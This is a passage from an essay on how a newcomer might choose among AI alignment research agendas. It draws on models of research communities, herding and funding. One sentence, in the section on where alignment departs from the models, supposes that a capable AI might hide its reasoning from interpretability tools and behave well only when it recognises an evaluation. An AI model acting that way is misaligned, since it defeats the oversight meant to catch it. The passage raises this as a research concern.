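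An agenda's small size is also evidence about how promising it is. 80,000 Hours treats neglectedness as a good sign only when others neglect an area for bad reasons, and its main example of a bad reason is that society cares too little about future generations. That reason does not explain neglect well within alignment, where most researchers share the goal of making AI safe and many will have considered the same agendas. Their decision to stay away is therefore stronger evidence against an agenda than society's indifference is against a cause. A commenter on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023) similarly argues that people already working hard on a problem are more likely to have a reason for ignoring a particular solution.

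People sometimes avoid an agenda for reasons that have little to do with its value. The work may need unusual mathematics, fall between two academic disciplines or take too long for a fellowship project. But if capable people worked on the agenda for years and left because they no longer believed in it, that counts against it. The graduate could ask people who left why they did.

### Where one agenda ends and another begins

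Estimates of neglectedness also depend on how broadly people define what they are measuring. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* recommends measuring the neglectedness of particular solutions, because a lot of money can go to a problem without funding the best solutions. For example, spending on preventing nuclear war is large, but only a small fraction of it goes to research on feeding people after one.

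Agenda A could contain such a gap. Suppose 400 of its 450 researchers work on a branch with a weight of 2 and the other 50 on a branch with a weight of 1. The next researcher would add 0.005 on the large branch and 0.020 on the small one, which is as much as they would add on B or C. O'Brien's respondents rated validating interpretability methods far above feature and circuit analysis, so a newcomer to interpretability might gain more by choosing the right branch than by leaving.

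Mixing two definitions gives wrong answers. Combining the weight of all of A with the head count of its small branch would produce 3/50, or 0.060, three times the correct figure. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* describes this error as mismatched boundaries. It is easy to make in alignment because people tend to describe an agenda's importance by the whole problem ("understanding what models are thinking") but count only the people who use one method.

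Another error is to treat two routes to the same result as separate agendas. If C is another way of solving A's problem, the two together have a weight of 3 and 500 people working on them. The next person on C then adds 3/500, or 0.006, rather than 0.020. A commenter on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gives the example of a biotechnology startup that has almost no competitors using its type of molecule but faces massive competition from everyone who makes tests for the same purpose.

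Findings also spill over between agendas. Interpretability researchers may build tools that evaluators use, and evaluators may discover behaviour for interpretability researchers to explain. Suppose each person on A also contributes a tenth as much to B and to C as a researcher there does. The 450 people on A then add the equivalent of 45 researchers to each of the smaller agendas. A newcomer would add about 0.009 on A, counting the help to B and C, compared with 0.014 on B and 0.011 on C. With this fairly modest spillover, B's advantage over A falls from 3 times to 1.5 times, and C's nearly disappears.

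Such estimates at least compare realistic alternatives. *Everything is neglected* points out that nearly any area gets less than it "should" because total giving is limited, so the claim that an area is neglected is trivial unless it includes a specific comparison. Every alignment agenda could probably use more people, but that does not help the graduate choose between two of them.

### Who counts as working on an agenda

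People who agree on an agenda's boundaries may still disagree on its size. The longest-running dispute is over how much to count academics who work on related problems outside the alignment field. Many study robustness, or how to specify what a system should aim for, and companies have commercial reasons to pay for similar work. Some safety researchers think this work contributes a lot. Others think that alignment needs focused attention and that people working on a different problem rarely help with its core.

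Outside help equivalent to m researchers changes the rule's w/n to w/(n + m). Suppose 1,000 academics work on questions close to agenda C, and nobody outside the field helps with A.

| Value of an academic, relative to a researcher on C | Effective size of C | Good added by the next researcher on C, relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70 | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 150 | the same |
| 90% | 950 | about a sixth |

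The disagreement about academics is easily wide enough to cover all three rows. The comparison would not change if outsiders helped every agenda in proportion to its size, but they probably help most with problems that are already recognised academic subjects or that affect commercial products.

80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and adjusts solvability for outside help, because doubling the number of dedicated researchers achieves less if others are already making most of the progress. Either method gives the same answer if used consistently. In the second row, for example, one could count only C's 50 dedicated researchers and reduce its weight to a third, because they make up a third of the effort.

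Current head counts also leave out past work. Cotton-Barratt's curve relates value to all the effort ever put into a field. If B's 100 researchers have been at work for 2 years and C's 50 for 10, B has had 200 researcher-years and C 500. Another researcher-year would then add 0.010 on B and 0.002 on C, although they looked equally good by head count. Someone who finds an old theoretical agenda with few people on it should therefore check how much earlier researchers tried.

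### Crowded agendas with little good work

A head count also treats everyone's work as equally useful. Some empirical researchers believe several accepted agendas are promising but that people are not executing them well enough and, in some cases, are hardly working on them. They think a newcomer who works quickly and well could double the good work being done on one of these agendas. On this view, the graduate should find out how many people are producing useful results and not be put off by the number nominally involved.

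Doubling the good work on an agenda is worth a lot in the logarithmic model, because it adds w · log(2) whatever the agenda's size. But one person can do this only by matching everyone else combined. That is plausible for a neglected project within a large agenda, where two or three people are making slow progress, but much less plausible for interpretability as a whole.

The argument also assumes that the newcomer would do better than the people already on A. If A's 450 people produce only 45 researchers' worth of good work, someone who does a full researcher's worth would add 3/45, or 0.067, more than three times as much as on B or C. A typical person on A would do a tenth of that work and add 0.0067, the same as before. The graduate would need evidence of being unusually good at this kind of work, such as finishing a trial project faster than the team expected.

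Researchers who recommend this approach accept that it is wrong for people who think the existing agendas are unpromising or already get too much work. The disagreement is partly about whether alignment is short of ideas or of people who can carry them out. If it is short of ideas, another fast experimenter on a crowded agenda will mostly produce results similar to those the field already has.

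## Whether separate choices add up to a good portfolio

Even if each newcomer weighs fit, replaceability and crowding correctly, their choices can add up to a poor portfolio for the field. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have studied this problem with simple models of research communities. The models leave out a lot, but they make it possible to compare motives and work out how bad the result can get.

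### When everyone backs the likelier method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Kitcher imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. They all agree that crystallography is more likely to work, so they all use it, and they never find the structure.

In one version of Kitcher's model, a method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, n, quickly at first and then more slowly towards a ceiling p:

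chance = p(1 − e^(−kn)).

Here k measures how quickly a method's chance of success rises with effort. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the group's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances. Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1, and the ceilings are 60% for crystallography and 30% for model-building.

| | Crystallography | Model-building | Group's chance of success |
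|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone backs the likelier method | 100 | 0 | 60.0% |
| Everyone wants the prize | 68 | 32 | 88.7% |
| Best split | 53 | 47 | 89.4% |

The prize-seekers care only about personal fame. If a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning the prize. With all 100 chemists on crystallography, each has a 0.6% chance of winning. The first to switch to model-building would have a 2.9% chance, so people keep switching until both methods offer about the same chance. When each method's chance of success rises quickly as chemists join, prize-seekers divide roughly in proportion to the two methods' maximum chances of success.

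The chemists who backed the likelier method did badly because they ignored each other. A group that cared only about finding the structure, and considered everyone's choices, would choose the best split between methods and beat the prize-seekers. Kitcher recognises this, but regards it as a different ideal of rationality from the traditional one, in which people judge a method by its own merits. He also separates believing a theory from working on it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical arguments seemed to rule out continental drift, yet a few geologists such as Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks science was better off because they did.

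Dividing the group is not always best. With N people in total, it is best when

ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN.

This condition holds, and the group should divide, when the whole group working on the better method would realise more than 1 − p₂/p₁ of that method's potential. This threshold is 50% if the better method's ceiling is twice the other's, and 90% if it is ten times the other's. A small field facing a very large problem may therefore do best to concentrate on one agenda, if it knows which is better.

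Prize-seekers can also get stuck on one method when, as Kitcher considers, methods progress slowly until enough people have joined. Suppose each method needs a fifth of the community to reach its maximum chance of success. In a community of 100 where everyone does crystallography, the first person to leave would cut their own chance of the prize from 0.6% to 0.2%, so nobody leaves. In a community of ten, the first to leave would raise it from 6% to 15%. Kitcher suggests that laboratories help large communities because a director can move several people at once. In the community of 100, three people who moved together would each have a slightly better chance than if they stayed.

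### Rewarding only the first discoverer

In science, credit usually goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this rule as a way of dividing researchers among research programmes to society's benefit.

Strevens compares the priority rule with a scheme called Marge, which rewards researchers for what they add to their own project's chance of success. The priority rule draws more researchers to the more promising project than Marge does, which is closer to the best allocation when both projects pursue the same discovery. Suppose the projects succeed independently, with chances of 60% and 30%. Raising the first chance by one percentage point raises the group's overall chance by 0.7 points, because the other project fails 70% of the time. Raising the second by one point adds only 0.4 points, but Marge rewards both increases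 equally.

The rule also has drawbacks. Romero (2017) argues that it discourages replication, because people who come second get little or nothing, and that the argument that it is efficient depends on first results being reliable. In alignment, this could mean too few people check whether an interpretability method explains what its inventors think it does.

*Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) raises a more basic objection, which is that Kitcher and Strevens assume researchers know what everyone else is doing and how each project responds to effort. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 researchers choosing between two equally valuable projects, the harder of which needed more people, and let each researcher see only colleagues within a certain distance. With full information, most researchers worked on the harder project. When they could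 see only half as far as they needed to see everyone, most worked on the easier one, and below about 30% of that distance, nobody worked on the harder one. Researchers who see few colleagues think both projects are nearly empty, so they expect to help most by joining the easier one.

Muldoon and Weisberg then gave everyone full information about each other but different beliefs about how hard the projects were. Between 1% and 12% of the 500 researchers ended up on the wrong project, depending on how much the beliefs varied and how different the projects were. With only 50 researchers, the figure was about 17%, and the error went the other way, towards the harder project. When researchers had varied beliefs and also knew about only a very small share of their colleagues, the two errors partly cancelled out. The direction of the errors is more informative than their size, because the percentages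 depend on an odd formula that gives a project half its maximum chance of success before anyone works on it.

The simulated researchers could not correct the problem by treating the colleagues they saw as a sample of the whole field. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that real researchers could either, because people mostly know others who work on similar things and have no good way to estimate the size of their field. Alignment researchers have a small advantage because Arb Research's map gives rough head counts for most agendas.

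### Three motives in one game

A game that Kleinberg and Oren introduced in 2011 (journal version 2022) can be used to compare motives directly. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) state it clearly in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*. Each researcher picks one project. A project is worth w to society if at least one person succeeds at it, and further successes add nothing. Each person on it succeeds independently with some probability p, and those who succeed split credit of w equally.

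Consider three kinds of researcher who might play this game:

- Credit-seekers choose the project where they expect the largest share of credit.
- Marginal thinkers choose the project where they would add most to the group's total.
- Ranking-followers choose the project with the highest value of w × p, whatever anyone else does.

If everyone has the same chance p of success on a project worth w, the kth person to join expects credit of w(1 − (1 − p)^k)/k but adds only wp(1 − p)^(k−1) to the project's expected value. In an invented example, project A is worth 8, project B is worth 3, and everyone has a 50% chance of success on either.

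| Number on the project, including the newcomer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: newcomer's expected credit | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.33 | 1.88 | 1.55 |
| A: what the newcomer adds | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B: newcomer's expected credit | 1.50 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| B: what the newcomer adds | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Five credit-seekers all choose A, because even the fifth expects 1.55 there and only 1.50 on B. Their expected total is 7.75. If the five are marginal thinkers instead, three choose A and two choose B, and their expected total is 9.25. The fifth credit-seeker on A expects 1.55 but adds only 0.25 to the group's total, because the other 1.30 is credit that the first four would otherwise have had.

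Five ranking-followers also all choose A, so they do no worse than the credit-seekers. But a sixth credit-seeker would expect only 1.31 from A and would choose B, while a sixth ranking-follower would still choose A, as would every later one.

Credit-seekers can do considerably worse than this. Suppose there are n researchers, one project is worth n, all the others are worth just under 1, and everyone is certain to succeed at whatever they try. If all n researchers choose the big project, each gets credit of exactly 1, so nobody gains by leaving for a smaller project, and the group produces n. If one person did the big project and each of the others took a different small one, the total would be nearly 2n − 1, which is almost 2 − 1/n times as much. With ten researchers, the group produces 10 when it could have produced nearly 19. Kleinberg and Oren proved that the best total is never more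 than 2 − 1/n times what credit-seekers with identical abilities achieve.

There is no such limit for ranking-followers. Suppose n projects are all certain to succeed, and one is worth 1.01 while the others are worth 1 each. Every ranking-follower chooses the first project, so the group produces 1.01 however many people it has. Credit-seekers would spread out, because two people sharing the first project would get only 0.505 each. Marginal thinkers would spread out too. With 100 researchers and at least 100 projects, either group would produce 100.01, about 99 times as much as the ranking-followers. The danger in rule one is that when two agendas are almost equally good, a tiny difference in the ranking is enough to send everyone to the same one.

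Real credit may spread people out less than the game suggests. Carmon and colleagues point out that two groups who publish similar results at about the same time do not each get half the usual credit, because papers that cite one will often cite the other. If everyone who succeeds gets full credit, credit-seekers behave exactly like ranking-followers. Even a 10% reduction for sharing a discovery does not help much. If the first of 100 projects is worth 1.12 and the others are worth 1 each, everyone still chooses the first, because 90% of 1.12 is 1.008.

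But many researchers hate being scooped. Carmon and colleagues modeled this as a penalty for seeing someone else succeed at your project. With identical researchers and a suitable penalty, the group always achieves at least two-thirds of the best possible total. In random cases with 50 identical researchers and 100 projects, the penalty improved the average result by more than 10% and brought it close to the optimum. This suggests that ordinary credit-seekers typically lose much less than half of the best possible total.

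Marginal thinkers with identical abilities produce the best possible allocation if they choose in turn and can see what earlier people chose. Each additional person on a project contributes less than the one before, such as 4, 2 and 1 on project A and 1.50 and 0.75 on project B. The first person makes the largest contribution available on any project, the second makes the next largest, and so on. The first n people therefore make the n largest contributions available, so no other allocation of n people could do better.

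### When researchers have different skills

The same reasoning can fail when people have different skills. Suppose Ana could solve an interpretability problem worth 100 units or a theory problem worth 99. Ben could solve the same interpretability problem, which adds nothing if Ana also solves it, or do a side project worth 1.

| | Interpretability | Theory | Side project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 99 | 0 |
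| Ben | 100 | 0 | 1 |

If Ana chooses first, she takes interpretability, because it adds one more unit than theory. Ben would then add nothing by working on interpretability too, so he does the side project and the total is 101. If Ana had chosen theory, Ben could have taken interpretability, for a total of 199. Once they are at 101, neither can raise the total alone. Ana would lower it by one unit if she switched to theory while Ben stayed on the side project, and Ben would lower it by one unit if he moved to interpretability. Like Carlie and Dave, each needs to consider what the other could do instead.

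The loss cannot be much larger than in this example. Gharesifard and Smith (2017), in *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information*, show that if returns diminish and extra work never does harm, people who choose in turn, seeing all earlier choices, achieve at least half of the best possible total. They trace this result to classic work on such step-by-step methods.

To prove this, imagine that after everyone has chosen, each researcher gets a twin, who takes the job that the researcher would have in the best allocation. The twins alone could produce the best total, so the researchers and twins together produce at least that much. But no twin can add more than the original researcher did, because the twin's job was worth at least as much when the researcher chose, and the researcher chose a job that added no less than that one would have. The twins therefore add no more than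 the researchers had already produced, so the best total is at most twice what the researchers achieved.

In 2002, Vetta proved a related theorem for what are now called valid utility games. It covers people who can keep switching projects until nobody wants to move. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) gives three conditions for these games: returns diminish, each player's reward is at least what they add to the total, and the rewards sum to no more than the total. Credit-seekers and marginal thinkers both meet these conditions, so neither group can lose more than half of the best possible total. Ranking-followers break the third condition. If 100 of them choose a project worth 1.01, each acts as if they personally produced 1.01, so the rewards they act on sum to 101.

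| Motive | Largest possible loss, identical researchers | Largest possible loss, different skills |
|---|---|---|
| Share of credit | Just under half | Half |
| Adding most at the margin, knowing others' choices | None | Half |
| Following the ranking | All but 1/n | All but 1/n |

Marginal thinkers need to see other people's choices to guarantee a better total than ranking-followers. Gharesifard and Smith show that marginal thinkers who see nobody else's choice can guarantee only 1/n of the best total, the same as ranking-followers. If each person sees some of the earlier choices, the guarantee depends on the size of the largest group in which each member can see the choices of all earlier members. An up-to-date list of who is working on what could therefore help the field more than a more accurate ranking.

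*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) shows that in valid utility games, the worst stable outcome is guaranteed to achieve only half the best possible total, however altruistic the players are. In some other games, altruism makes the worst stable outcome worse. Suppose ten teams share the cost of a $100 computing cluster, and an equally good one is available for $1. A selfish team would leave, because it would pay $1 instead of $10. A team that cared only about the total bill would stay, because the other nine would keep the old cluster running and the total would rise to $101. Unless the altruistic teams agree to move together, they could all keep paying for the expensive cluster. Altruists can still do better than selfish players if they settle on a good outcome at the start, so altruism makes agreement more valuable but does not remove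 the need for it.

### Races for big problems and appetite for risk

The game leaves out the timing of results, which can matter a lot in alignment. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists who decide whether to leave their usual research and enter a race for a major discovery. Each entrant spends resources on setting up and gives up their ordinary work until someone solves the problem. An entrant's chance of winning equals their share of the entrants' total ability.

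In their example, three linguists could try to decode an ancient inscription. Solving it is worth 20 to the winner and entering costs 4. Alice has an ability of 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4. Entrants give up ordinary work worth 5 in total, whoever enters, because a larger group works for a shorter time. The table shows what each entrant can expect to gain overall, with time measured in years.

| Who enters | Alice | Bob | Carol | Expected time to solve |
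|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 11.0 | – | – | 0.50 |
| Alice and Bob | 6.0 | 1.0 | – | 0.33 |
| Alice and Carol | 6.7 | – | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| All three | 3.9 | −0.05 | −0.8 | 0.26 |

The two stable outcomes are Alice with Bob and Alice with Carol. Bergstrom and colleagues consider the first more plausible, because Carol would lose more than Bob would by entering a race that already had two people in it.

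Whether Bob should enter depends on how urgent the problem is. His entry costs 4 and brings the solution forward by two months. If a two-month delay matters little, Bob gains by entering but the field wastes a linguist's set-up cost. If it matters a lot, Carol should enter too, because she would save nearly another month, but she would lose by entering. The same incentives can therefore draw too many people into one race and too few into another. An alignment problem that the field has to solve before companies build a certain kind of system could easily attract too few researchers, even if the agenda already looks crowded.

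Bergstrom and colleagues also find that publishing partial results does not always speed up progress. Sharing helps everyone when people have to work on the problem. But when they can leave, some may collect the credit for the easy first stages and then drop out, even though they would have stayed to the end if only a complete solution had earned credit.

Competition affects how much risk researchers take as well as which problem they choose. *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) models researchers competing for a limited number of equal prizes, such as faculty jobs, which go to the most valuable successes. It assumes that projects less likely to succeed are worth more if they do. In a large group with one prize for every four researchers, the model predicts that everyone chooses a project with a 25% chance of success. A safer project would succeed more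 often but lose to more valuable ones, while a riskier project would fail more often without winning a bigger prize.

If people can stay out of the contest, their choices depend on how much winning is worth. Suppose an elite journal has room for papers from a quarter of the researchers. If a paper there is worth twice as much as a paper elsewhere, half of the researchers choose projects with a 50% chance of success and the other half choose safe ones. If it is worth five times as much, all the researchers choose projects with a 25% chance of success.

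Gross and Bergstrom see this as a useful counterweight to the many incentives for cautious work. It could also push researchers to take too much risk. In the contest that everyone has to enter, the risk they take depends on the number of prizes, not on how much more valuable the risky projects are. Suppose a risky project has a 25% chance of success. Choosing it over a safe one multiplies expected output by 2.5 if success is worth ten times as much as the safe project, but halves expected output if it is worth only twice as much. Researchers make the same choice in both cases. Fellows competing for a few jobs in alignment may face similar pressure to produce something striking, whether or not it makes AI safer.

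These incentives also shape which research groups survive. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated 100 laboratories, half cautious and half risk-taking. As old laboratories closed, students from the laboratories with the most credit founded new ones. Risk-takers could spread because a few succeeded enough to place many students, but cautious laboratories had the advantage if students could not repeat their supervisor's success. An alignment agenda that mentors can divide into four-month projects for fellows might grow for the same reason, even if each person in it would have contributed more elsewhere.

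### Populations of AI research agents

Some of these ideas could be tested with AI agents, without waiting years for people to build careers. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a population of about ten thousand agents organised like a scientific community. A few hundred lead investigators propose projects, and the best proposals receive shares of a fixed budget of computing power. The designers can make some investigators favour unusual ideas and others favour building on existing results.

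Asaria and colleagues do not measure how the agents spread over problems. They say that swarms tend to duplicate work and herd, but they have not yet compared their design with an unorganised swarm or a central planner. When they do, they plan to measure the diversity of the funded projects.

Their own agents did converge on one technique, building a larger model from a smaller trained one, although they were told only to improve the first stage of training for language models. This is weak evidence about what agents do when left alone, because the person in charge wrote each later call for proposals in response to the agents' earlier papers. The convergence could also have been a good use of the budget. Several laboratories that never exchanged messages tested the same claim about the technique and got conflicting answers. The community would not have discovered this if each laboratory had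 taken a different problem. In Kleinberg and Oren's game, a second success on a project adds nothing, so the game undervalues this kind of checking.

### Where alignment departs from the models

In the models, everyone has the correct value and chance of success for every project. Expert surveys in alignment do not come close to providing these figures. Muldoon and Weisberg point out that nobody can learn a new research programme's chance of success by running it many times, so any figure is a guess. Dividing researchers between projects gives some protection against a wrong guess. If Kitcher's chemists had mixed up the two ceilings, the split of 53 and 47 would still have an 89% chance of success, but putting everyone on crystallography would have a 30% chance instead of the expected 60%.

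Dividing researchers among agendas gives more protection when the agendas fail for different reasons. Kitcher assumes that only one method can succeed, which is the most favourable case for hedging. If the two methods succeeded independently, the same split would have a 72% chance of success. If model-building could work only when crystallography also worked, the group would gain nothing by dividing, and its chance would be about 60%. Some alignment agendas probably share weaknesses. For example, a model capable enough to hide its reasoning from interpretability tools might also behave well whenever it recognised an evaluation, so interpretability and evaluations could fail together. A small agenda that would still work in that case adds more to the portfolio than another agenda that would fail too.

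People on the same agenda may also succeed or fail together. In the game with projects A and B, each person had an independent 50% chance. Suppose instead that A's central idea is either right, so that anyone can make it work, or wrong, so that nobody can. The first person on A would still add 4 units in expectation, but the second would add nothing instead of 2. Most agendas fall in between, since even a sound idea takes skill and luck to develop. The more an agenda depends on one untested idea, the fewer people it needs to test that idea.

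Alignment researchers also disagree about goals, while the models use one scale of value for the whole group. This disagreement can spread people across agendas without any coordination. If 70% of researchers think interpretability is best and 30% prefer theory, the field divides 70 to 30 even though everyone just follows their own ranking. Following a ranking can cause unlimited loss only when people trust the same ranking. But nothing ensures that opinions divide in useful proportions. Persuading all researchers to adopt the same values might make the portfolio worse unless they also started considering each other's choices.

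Finally, real researchers can divide their time among several projects, and their projects affect one another. Working on several projects does not by itself undo the guarantee of at least half the best total, because each player in the utility games that Chen and colleagues describe can choose a set of projects. The guarantee fails when projects are complementary. Suppose Ana could build a detector for deception and Ben the test for it, which are worth 10 units together and nothing separately. Each of them could instead do a small project worth 1 unit. If both do the small projects, neither can raise the total by switching alone, so they produce 2 units when 10 were possible. Ana and Ben would still produce 2 units if the detector and test were worth 1,000 together.

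## Why researchers cluster on the same agendas

Most models of research communities assume that people know what each project is worth. Newcomers to alignment don't know this, so they look at what others have chosen, who could supervise them, which projects produce results and which jobs pay well. Each of these can lead many newcomers to the same agenda, and their choices then change what the next newcomer sees. Some of the resulting clustering is sensible, but some is herding, meaning that people follow others into an agenda more than its marginal value justifies.

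### Copying choices without seeing the reasons

Suppose theory is better than interpretability, but nobody knows this. Each newcomer studies both and forms a private opinion that has a 60% chance of being right. They choose in turn, and each can see earlier choices but not the opinions behind them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) analyzed the outcome of this kind of sequential choice in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

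The first newcomer follows their own opinion. If the second has the same opinion, they make the same choice. If they disagree, the evidence is evenly balanced and they toss a coin. The third newcomer then sees one of three situations:

| First two choices | Probability | What the third newcomer does |
|---|---|---|
| Both theory | 48% | Chooses theory, whatever their own opinion |
| Both interpretability | 28% | Chooses interpretability, whatever their own opinion |
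| One of each | 24% | Follows their own opinion, as the first newcomer did |

The 28% is the chance that the first two were both wrong (16%) plus the chance that the first was wrong and the second was right but lost the coin toss (12%). A third newcomer who privately prefers theory but sees two people in interpretability reasons that the first person's choice cancels out their own opinion and that the second person probably agreed with the first, so it is rational to follow them. But then no one can infer the third person's opinion from their choice, so the fourth newcomer and everyone after that are in the same position. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

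If the first two choices differ, the process starts again with the next two people. The group therefore settles on the wrong agenda with probability 28/(28 + 48), or about 37%. One person deciding alone would be wrong 40% of the time, so the group does only slightly better. If 101 people wrote down their private opinions and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

A long cascade contains no more evidence than a short one. Whether two people or 200 have joined interpretability, an outsider should be only 63% confident that it is the better agenda, and a newcomer who privately disagrees should be 53% confident. Because confidence stays this low, cascades are easy to stop. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that an agenda is worth the same however many people join it. If returns diminish, so that a third researcher in interpretability adds over an eighth less than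 a first researcher in theory, the newcomer who disagrees should follow their own opinion. People who take crowding into account are therefore much less likely to start a cascade.

New information can also end a cascade, even if it is less reliable than a single person's opinion. A village in New Mexico may be an example. The share of growers there planting a new hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, but by 1949 the share had fallen back to 3% because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse.

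Alignment researchers publish much of their reasoning, which makes the model less realistic for people who read that reasoning. When people can see earlier opinions as well as choices, contrary opinions accumulate and eventually change the group's behaviour. The graduate would be more at risk if they had read only job advertisements and lists of fellowship projects, which mostly show what other people have chosen.

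### One ranking, one error

A public ranking can make matters worse even if it is slightly more accurate than anyone's own judgement. Suppose a ranking has a 61% chance of putting the better agenda first, and newcomers' private opinions are still right 60% of the time. The first newcomer does best to follow the ranking, whatever their own opinion. Their choice therefore tells the second newcomer nothing, so the second does best to follow the ranking too, as does everyone after them. The whole group is wrong 39% of the time, whereas late arrivals would be wrong 37% of the time without a ranking. The ranking makes the first two people one percentage point more likely to be right, but it hurts everyone after them because the first two no longer reveal their own opinions through their choices.

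A respected researcher who chooses first also leads others to cluster on the same agenda. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that the group might do better if the best-informed people chose last, though they find it hard to see how this would happen.

If the ranking were much better, say right 80% of the time, each newcomer would do better by following it than by trusting their own opinion. But if everyone followed it, they would all be on the wrong agenda in the other 20% of cases. If they all trusted their own opinions instead, about 60% would be on the right agenda in every case. A field that needs at least some people on the right agenda might reasonably prefer that.

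Several independent rankings are safer than one. In another example in the 1992 paper, 1,000 people choose in turn, and each person's private opinion is right 75% of the time. The chance of ending in the right cascade is 81% with no public information, 86% with an average of one public signal, and 98% with an average of ten. Each public signal is as accurate as one person's opinion, and the signals' errors are independent, which may not be true of expert surveys.

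### When sharing results does harm

Sharing everything they know, which seems to be the remedy for a cascade, can cause a different problem when researchers have to work on an agenda to learn whether it is any good. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), gives the example of four medical researchers who can use an old treatment or test a new one. The new treatment is better, but the researchers put the probability of that at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two test it. There is a 16% chance that both get misleading results. If that happens and all four share what they found, even the most optimistic researcher drops to 46%. Nobody tests the new treatment again, and further work with the old one cannot reveal the mistake. If the optimist hadn't heard about the other bad result, they would still have been at 56% and would have run another test.

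Zollman then simulated small groups of researchers 10,000 times for each of several communication networks. Groups in a ring, where each person saw only two neighbours' results, found the better method more often, but more slowly, than groups in which everyone saw all the results.

The benefit of limited communication depends heavily on how hard it is to tell the methods apart. In Zollman's simulations, one method worked 50% of the time and the other 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran similar simulations over a much wider range of settings. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group fell below 2% when the better method worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better method every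 time and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

Limited communication therefore helps only when researchers are few, data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. Small alignment agendas may well meet these conditions, since a group of three produces few results and nobody can yet test a method on the systems it is meant for. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out better remedies than ignoring good data. Some researchers can keep working on an unpopular option, or the group can demand more evidence before abandoning it. If two papers on the learning-theoretic agenda were disappointing, the field would lose little if one or two people carried on, and researchers would find out if the papers had been misleading.

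Some evidence suggests that communication makes real researchers' methods more alike. *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020) describes a field experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani in which 733 programmers competed to write an algorithm. Those who could not communicate tried a much wider range of approaches. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) reports that claims about how drugs affect genes were much less likely to replicate if they came from centralised scientific communities, because the experiments were not really independent. For alignment, this means that results from five groups who learned a method from the same mentor provide less confirmation than results from five groups who learned it separately.

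People may also copy whichever theory seems to be working best. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations in which each scientist collected data, fitted a small neural network to it and sometimes copied parts of other scientists' networks. The scientists could check a theory only against data they had collected, while Louis and Dubova could check it against the true pattern. All the groups overestimated their theories. Those that preferred to copy apparently successful theories overestimated them more and explored a narrower range, so they discarded bad theories efficiently but missed better ones. The problem grew as the simulated world became more complex. Similarly, an alignment method's success on today's models is little evidence that it will work on more capable systems that researchers have not been able to test.

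### Mentors train people in their own agendas

Newcomers also cluster because they can join only agendas that have room for them. Suppose interpretability has 100 mentors and theory has 10. Each mentor trains two people a year, and one trainee in ten becomes a mentor. In the first year, there are 200 places in interpretability and 20 in theory, so a newcomer who takes a place at random has a 91% chance of ending up in interpretability. The number of mentors on each agenda grows by 20% a year, so after five years there are about 249 in interpretability and 25 in theory.

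The ratio is still ten to one, and it would be the same even if theory were far more valuable at the margin. Early researchers' interests determined what later ones could learn, so the imbalance arose without anyone copying others or misjudging the evidence. It grows if trainees on the larger agenda also write courses, software and introductory posts, which make it easier for the next newcomer to start there.

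Demand from students can in turn change what mentors work on. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how some academics in natural language processing took up mechanistic interpretability because so many students wanted supervision in it. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe half-jokingly attributed the field's appeal partly to students needing advisors and funders needing grant recipients.

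The same article argues that a small circle of funders and friends makes the clustering worse. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving has granted more than $205 million to groups working on the risks of transformative AI, and donors with similar views fund much of newcomers' training. A few grantmakers who misjudge an agenda can affect the whole field, much as a single wrong ranking can. Personal ties also save time. Alex Altair, who had recently been choosing people for a research team, told Transformer that vetting a stranger takes much more work than taking on someone familiar.

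This is good evidence that the connections exist, but the article does not report how many people chose a different agenda because of them. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Shared funders could even spread researchers across more agendas if they deliberately looked for neglected work. Fellowship programmes could do the same when selecting mentors, since they usually have more mentor applicants than places.

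### Problems that produce results

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the field mostly works on easy problems instead of important ones. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

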